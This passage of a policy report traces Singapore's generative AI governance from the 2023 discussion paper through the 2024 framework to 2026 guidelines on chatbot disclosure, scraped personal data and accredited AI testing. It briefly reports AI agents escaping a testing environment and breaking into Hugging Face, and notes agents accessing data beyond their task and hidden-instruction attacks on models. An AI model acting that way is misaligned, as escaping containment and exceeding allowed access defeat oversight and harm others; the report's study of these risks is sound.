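Soon and Tan (2023), two researchers at Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies, criticised the country's voluntary AI frameworks in general in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, published two months after the discussion paper. They called the frameworks a necessary first step, but pointed out that organisations can ignore them without consequence and that companies decide for themselves whether their own systems are high-risk. They suggested that the law might require developers to exercise due diligence and deployers to assess risks, and might give people harmed by an AI decision a right to challenge it. Their criticism applies at least as strongly to the discussion paper, which gave companies even less detail to follow.

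The best reply to this criticism is that voluntary guidance lets the government learn what works before it commits to a law. In the July 2026 reply, the ministry said that sector guidelines give regulators useful feedback even when compliance is not compulsory. By May 2026 the AI Verify Foundation's testing sandbox had tested 30 applications, according to the Singapore government. Voluntary guidelines do produce useful feedback, but it comes mostly from companies willing to take part, and the firms with the most to hide may well be the least likely to volunteer.

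The reply also assumes that the learning eventually leads to a decision. Sylvia Lim, a member of Parliament, asked what would lead the government to turn its 2026 guidance on AI agents into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The ministry, MDDI, did not specify this in its answer of 6 May 2026 and said it would keep monitoring and adjusting. Patrick Tay, another member, asked for risk assessments, human oversight and penalties in employment "instead of relying on voluntary frameworks" (MOM, *Written answer to PQ on strengthening safeguards for employment related AI*, 2026). Starting with voluntary measures was reasonable in 2023, but the case for keeping them weakens each year that the government names no condition for moving to enforceable standards.

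### The companies have an interest in the rules

Another objection, which is this report's own and not a published critic's, is conflict of interest. Aicadium planned to offer the kind of testing that the paper recommends, and companies that sell generative AI help steer the Foundation that develops the tests. Even in good faith, such companies could prefer tests that their products pass or consider strict regulation premature.

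One reply is that IMDA needed the expertise. Lee Wan Sie told CNBC that the government of a small country "may not have all the answers". In the same report, Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at DataRobot, said that industry's involvement in such toolkits benefits both sides, though her employer is part of that industry. The proposals are better evidence that the paper is not simply a list of what the industry wanted, because disclosing training data and submitting to outside tests would cost developers money and might embarrass them. Open-source tools also let outsiders inspect how a test works.

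These replies answer the charge that the companies captured the paper, but not the worry that companies will influence later decisions about what counts as a pass. Their influence matters most there, and IMDA and Aicadium left those decisions for later. They could have reduced the problem by proposing that people with no product to sell have a say. Aicadium's description of itself at the back of the paper mentions its interest in "AI assurance", so an attentive reader could notice the conflict, but neither author points it out.

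### The gravest risks are left aside

The last objection, also this report's own, is to the decision to leave existential risk out of the proposals. IMDA and Aicadium had some good reasons. Singapore could do little on its own about models that companies train abroad, and the firms already deploying chatbots needed practical advice. They devoted the whole fifth area to calling for research on the problem of control, but proposed little else to address it. They never said whether they agreed with the experts who wanted tighter controls.

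Events have made this omission look worse. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share software and models. In October Teo called frontier companies' safeguards against misuse insufficient (Chee, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*, 2026). Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that "loss of control is a very real risk" (IANS, *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks*, 2026). He opposed a halt to AI development and called for talks on a United Nations convention. A month later Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting serious AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

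IMDA and Aicadium could hardly have predicted these incidents, and their suggestion that AI testers borrow vulnerability reporting from cybersecurity is consistent with Wong's pilot. Still, in 2023 they put loss of control mostly among the "longer term considerations", and the government now treats it as a present problem that needs international rules.

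## How did the paper feed into the 2024 framework, and what was carried out?

The first follow-up was on testing. In October 2023, four months after the discussion paper, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA published *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations*, a survey of existing tests for large language models. They recommended an initial set covering robustness, factual accuracy, bias, toxic output and data governance. A common list was an obvious first remedy for a problem IMDA and Aicadium had complained about in June, that developers each used their own benchmarks. IMDA and the Foundation also opened an evaluation sandbox, where developers, deployers and outside testers could try such tests on real applications.

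In the 2024 framework, the Foundation and IMDA wrote that benchmarks and red-teaming "still fall far short" of a robust assessment. Most tests focused more on how well a model performed for its users than on its underlying safety. There were too few tools for testing models that handle images or sound as well as text, and too few tests for dangerous capabilities.

### From the draft to the final text

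Teo announced a draft of the framework at Davos in January 2024, and the draft is officially dated 16 January. According to Marketing-Interactive, IMDA said the draft integrated ideas from the discussion paper. In the final text of 30 May, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA write that the framework "builds on the policy ideas highlighted in our Discussion Paper". They also credit discussions with other governments, international organisations, researchers and leading AI companies.

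The consultation ran until 15 March and drew over 70 responses from companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, audit firms, and government bodies including the US Department of Commerce. IMDA (2024) reported that respondents endorsed the framework as "comprehensive and robust", though IMDA was summarising comments on its own work. The final version kept the nine headings of the draft, which is archived as AGORA's *Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), and most of the edits were small.

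Trade bodies for copyright owners, including the Motion Picture Association and the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, were among those that commented on the January draft. The final text describes the owners' concerns in more detail but recommends no new policy. The draft mentioned concern about copyright owners' consent, and the final text adds that this concern is particularly about payment and licensing. A footnote lists what the owners wanted, including a right to opt out of the legal exceptions for data mining, and gives the opposing argument that training does not copy the creative expression in a work. Like the draft, the final text says policymakers should encourage open dialogue and look for balanced solutions. Singapore's own law includes a data mining exception, so granting an opt-out would probably have meant changing that law.

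The section on incident reporting changed a little more. IMDA and the Foundation added that developers should keep monitoring their systems to find malfunctions before users do, and that rules for reporting AI incidents should fit with existing reporting regimes. A bank or a telecoms company, for example, may already have to report the same failure to another regulator.

### Six areas become nine

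Most of the nine headings come from the discussion paper, but some of the material moved.

| 2024 framework | Where it was in the discussion paper | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Accountability | Adds ways to compensate users after harm |
| Data | Data use | Adds privacy-enhancing technologies and more on data quality |
| Trusted development and deployment | Model development and deployment | Takes over the disclosure label from accountability |
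| Incident reporting | A brief mention of vulnerability reporting, under assurance | Becomes a heading of its own |
| Testing and assurance | Assurance and evaluation | Suggests accrediting testers |
| Security | No area of its own; attacks on models came up under research and testing | Becomes a heading of its own |
| Content provenance | Accountability | Becomes a heading of its own |
| Safety and alignment research | Safety and alignment research | Adds tests for dangerous abilities |
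| AI for public good | Generative AI for public good | Adds use of AI in public services, and sustainability |

Content provenance gained the most from having its own heading, because the Foundation and IMDA set out the weaknesses of marking AI content there. There was no common standard, so only the company that watermarked an image could read the watermark. Some online tools and platforms stripped out provenance information, and few consumers understood it. Malicious users might also exploit the marks to make a fake look authentic. The Foundation and IMDA proposed working with publishers and platforms to display the information, and agreeing on which kinds of edit need a label. They also said technical solutions would probably need enforcement behind them, which went further than IMDA and Aicadium had in 2023.

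Under incident reporting, the Foundation and IMDA suggest that AI developers handle safety flaws the way software companies handle security flaws. In software, an outside researcher reports a flaw privately, and the company typically has 90 days to fix it, then publishes the flaw and credits the researcher. After an incident, the AI developer might have to notify the public and the government, depending on how serious it is. The Foundation and IMDA call the definition of a "severe" incident key, but they don't provide one in the framework. For reference, they cite the EU's AI Act, which gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident.

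The security heading covers attacks on the model itself. Ordinary security software works partly by restricting what machines can send each other, but a chatbot has to accept almost anything a person types. An attacker can hide an instruction in ordinary language, which a firewall is poorly suited to detect. The Foundation and IMDA call for new filters on what goes into a model and for forensic tools that could find malicious code hidden inside one.

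### A label with seven items

The "nutrition label" of 2023 had four elements, and the "food label" of 2024 has seven: training data, training infrastructure, evaluation results, safety measures, risks and limitations, intended use, and the protection of user data. Infrastructure (including, where possible, an estimate of environmental impact) and user data are new, but much of the rest comes from splitting the old entry on capabilities, limitations and test results. The new list has no separate entry for capabilities and no longer mentions "restricted" uses. A developer could perhaps cover these under intended use or risks, but a deployer would want them stated plainly.

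The move from accountability to development changed the label's purpose slightly. IMDA and Aicadium had wanted it mainly to help divide responsibility between developers and deployers. In the framework, developers would use it to report which common safety practices they had used, such as training on human feedback and filtering harmful output. The Foundation and IMDA hoped a standard format would make models easier to compare. They left the industry to agree on how much detail to give, with help from governments or third parties if necessary.

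### Safety nets, thresholds and principles

IMDA and Aicadium had left open who is liable when something goes wrong, and the framework covers this in more detail. It starts from the principle that responsibility should follow control, so whoever can prevent a harm should do so. A deployer has more control over a model whose weights it can download than over one it reaches through another company's service, so duties might be divided differently in the two cases. The Foundation and IMDA want developers to lead the work on dividing these duties because developers know their models best.

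The Foundation and IMDA accept that no division of duties will cover every case, and suggest some safety nets. One is indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had already begun to cover certain risks for their customers, such as copyright claims by third parties. Governments might also update the law to make it easier for people to prove that an AI product harmed them. For cases that are still not covered, the Foundation and IMDA raise the idea of no-fault insurance, which pays regardless of who is to blame.

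No-fault insurance would help the customer who mixed the two cleaning products if the developer and the firm had both done everything asked of them. But the framework says only that such insurance "could be considered", and doesn't say who would pay the premiums. Liability was still under discussion two years later. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) lists a new discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, in which a legal working group raised issues about how existing law applies.

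The other big change concerns special controls for the most powerful models, on which IMDA and Aicadium took no position in 2023. In the framework, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA write that developers will need to be more open with governments about models that could affect national security or society. They also see room for policymakers to set risk thresholds, with extra oversight for any model above them. They name no threshold or measure of risk, so a developer couldn't tell whether its model would qualify. A government would probably need some legal power to impose such oversight. Linklaters' *Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI 2024* likewise says that some of the recommendations, if adopted, could move Singapore from voluntary rules towards binding AI law.

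Both the safety nets and the thresholds were already in the January draft, so they weren't concessions won in the consultation.

The core principles also differ. IMDA and Aicadium kept five principles from the 2020 framework, but the closing list of the 2024 framework replaces explainability with security. The Foundation and IMDA give no reason, though they note that large models "lack interpretability" and list research into the inner workings of models as a promising field. One likely explanation is that nobody could yet explain in detail how a large model arrives at an answer, which made explainability awkward to ask of companies. It seems to have become a research goal more than a principle for companies to meet now.

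### Disclosure: the chatbot info card

On 20 July 2026, more than two years after the framework, IMDA published guidelines on what companies should tell the public about their chatbots, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore new transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots* (2026). The main idea in IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* is an "info card", a single page or document that answers four questions:

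- What can the chatbot do, and what is it not for?
- How reliable and safe is it?
- What happens to the user's data?
- How can a user report a problem?

IMDA chose the questions after interviewing local users. Its examples of harm include a man who reportedly followed a chatbot's dietary advice in 2025 and was hospitalised after replacing table salt with sodium bromide. A card could warn users to check such advice, but it would help only those who read it. IMDA therefore also asks deployers to show a short safety statement, with a link to the card, when someone first uses the chatbot.

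The guidelines are voluntary. IMDA encourages companies to make at least one "substantive" disclosure under each question, meaning one specific enough for a user to act on. A warning that the chatbot makes factual errors and that users should verify important answers counts, but "We take safety seriously" doesn't. A company could therefore meet the minimum for the card with four substantive sentences. It can describe how well its safeguards work without publishing any scores, so users will still find it hard to compare two chatbots on safety.

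The info card resembles the label that IMDA and Aicadium proposed, but the label was meant to inform deployers, whereas the card comes from the deployer and is for consumers. A deployer need only pass on what it can reasonably find out about the underlying model, and IMDA does not expect it to vouch for the developer's safety tests. IMDA says that developers should give deployers the information they need, but the guidelines include no standard form for doing so. The 2023 proposal has therefore been only partly carried out.

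IMDA mentions neither the discussion paper nor the 2024 framework in the guidelines, and it compares the card to a medical label. A direct link is plausible because the same agency was involved throughout, but the evidence is little more than a resemblance. Indiplomacy also reported that the ministry was consulting companies on AI "nutrition labels", the term IMDA and Aicadium had used, which hints at a connection. Teo said then that Singapore might start with a voluntary scheme and see how well it worked before deciding on mandatory steps.

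In September, Cassandra Lee, a member of Parliament, asked whether the government would make basic disclosures compulsory for sensitive uses, such as healthcare or services for children. MDDI (2026) called the guidelines a "voluntary baseline" and listed the factors it would consider, but made no commitment.

### Scraped personal data: the 2026 guidelines

In the 2023 paper, IMDA and Aicadium said it was unclear whether a developer could reasonably scrape personal data from the internet to train a model. The data protection regulator, the PDPC, answered most of that question three years later, on the same day as the chatbot guidelines. It had consulted on a draft from 2 June to 1 July.

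Singapore's data protection law has an exception for personal data that is "publicly available". Drew Network Asia's *Singapore* explains this as data generally available to the public with few or no restrictions. If anyone can open a web page freely, a developer can rely on the exception to scrape it for training without asking for consent.

Much of the web is behind what the PDPC calls a "digital barrier", a technical or financial measure that meaningfully restricts access, such as a paywall, a login or software that blocks automated programs. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* (2026), data behind a barrier can still count as publicly available. The developer has to consider what the barrier is for, whom it keeps out, how many steps it takes to get past it, and whether the same data is freely available elsewhere.

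A newspaper's paywall exists to earn money, anyone who pays can get past it, and free sites may carry the same facts about the same people. These points favour treating the personal data in the newspaper's articles as publicly available. The case is much weaker for a patient support group where a moderator approves each member, because that barrier exists to keep the public out.

In doubtful cases the developer must write down its reasoning and show it to the PDPC on request. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026), people and organisations who don't want others to scrape the personal data they put online should set up suitable barriers. This puts much of the work on the people whose data it is, even though they can't set up barriers when their names appear on someone else's open website.

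Some of the old doubt remains. DSCI's *Brief on Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data* (2026), which covers the June draft, notes that the exception is subject to a test of reasonableness under section 18 of the Act. Guidelines cannot remove a statutory test. A developer now knows that scraping open pages is acceptable in principle, but someone could still argue that a particular use was unreasonable.

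The PDPC also addressed data that companies already hold about their own users. A general notice that the company may use personal data for "new product development" is not enough to obtain consent for large-scale training, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore AI-specific notification requirement* (2026). A company that needs consent must say that it will use the data to develop AI. People can also ask for corrections, which IMDA and Aicadium had suggested in 2023. Removing a false statement from a trained model is technically difficult, so the PDPC suggests filtering the model's output until better methods exist.

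The guidelines are advisory, but they interpret binding duties. Rajah & Tann's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* expects them to play "a key role" in deciding whether an organisation has broken the law. That gives them more force than the chatbot guidelines. Although they cover only personal data, they come closer than anything else here to the shared responsibility framework of 2023, because they set out separate duties for model providers, those who build systems on the models, and those who use the systems.

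GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity* reports that 40 organisations responded to this consultation and recommended more examples of digital barriers, so the PDPC expanded its list.

The link to the discussion paper is less direct than the shared subject suggests. In the 2024 framework, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA recommended that regulators explain how privacy law applies to generative AI, and cited the PDPC's guidelines on AI that makes recommendations and decisions as an example. Rahmat Lim & Partners say that the 2026 guidelines build on those guidelines. According to Data Protection Report's *Singapore proposes governance framework for generative AI* (2024), the PDPC had already proposed the earlier guidelines in July 2023, so this work had partly separate origins. But IMDA is also the PDPC, so it probably still had in mind the question it had raised in the discussion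 paper.

### Outside testing: from a pilot to accreditation

Independent testing has gone furthest in practice. According to TechNode Global, the Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025, pairing 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations that were using generative AI in fields such as finance and healthcare. The aim was to find out how to test working applications, which differs from testing the underlying models. A hospital, for example, needs to know whether its own system summarises records correctly, which it can't learn from the model's score on a general benchmark.

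IMDA turned the lessons into a "starter kit", a guide to testing applications built on language models. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* quotes an official, Mr Tan, who said the kit "draws on insights" from the pilot. According to a release on PR Newswire, the first version dealt with four common risks: hallucination, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and prompts designed to make the system misbehave.

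The Foundation and IMDA had suggested in the 2024 framework that an accreditation scheme could eventually ensure that testers were independent and competent. Teo announced one, reportedly the first in Asia, on 18 May 2026 (EDB, *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026). ("Jailbreaking" means getting an AI system to ignore its safeguards.) Under AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation*, assessors check a firm's technical skill against guidelines such as the starter kit. They also look at its track record, finances and capacity, and want a commitment to do business in Singapore. That last condition has little to do with testing skill, but it fits IMDA's other job of developing the economy.

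The scheme helps companies that want an outside test decide whom to hire, but it doesn't require any company to get one.

IMDA presented the accreditation scheme again on 14 October 2026, together with a test kit for AI agents and a taskforce on cyber-threats (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). The kit, called the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, has a four-step process that includes identifying risks and designing tests (Telecompaper, *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*). It followed reports of agents acting in unintended ways (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, 2026).

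Agents need different tests because they can reach a good result by a bad method. An agent might book the right flight after reading emails that it had no reason to open, and a tester who looked only at the booking would miss this. The kit therefore covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) calls the kit a first version, so IMDA presumably expects to revise it. Singapore has a separate Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which it updated in 2026 with new best practices and case studies from companies such as PwC and Tencent.

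To get its testing methods adopted abroad, Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* states that the proposal builds on the AI Verify toolkit and the first starter kit. In 2024, the Foundation and IMDA had recommended pursuing international standardisation once testing methods were mature enough. If other countries adopt the standard, developers will have less justification for each choosing their own benchmarks.
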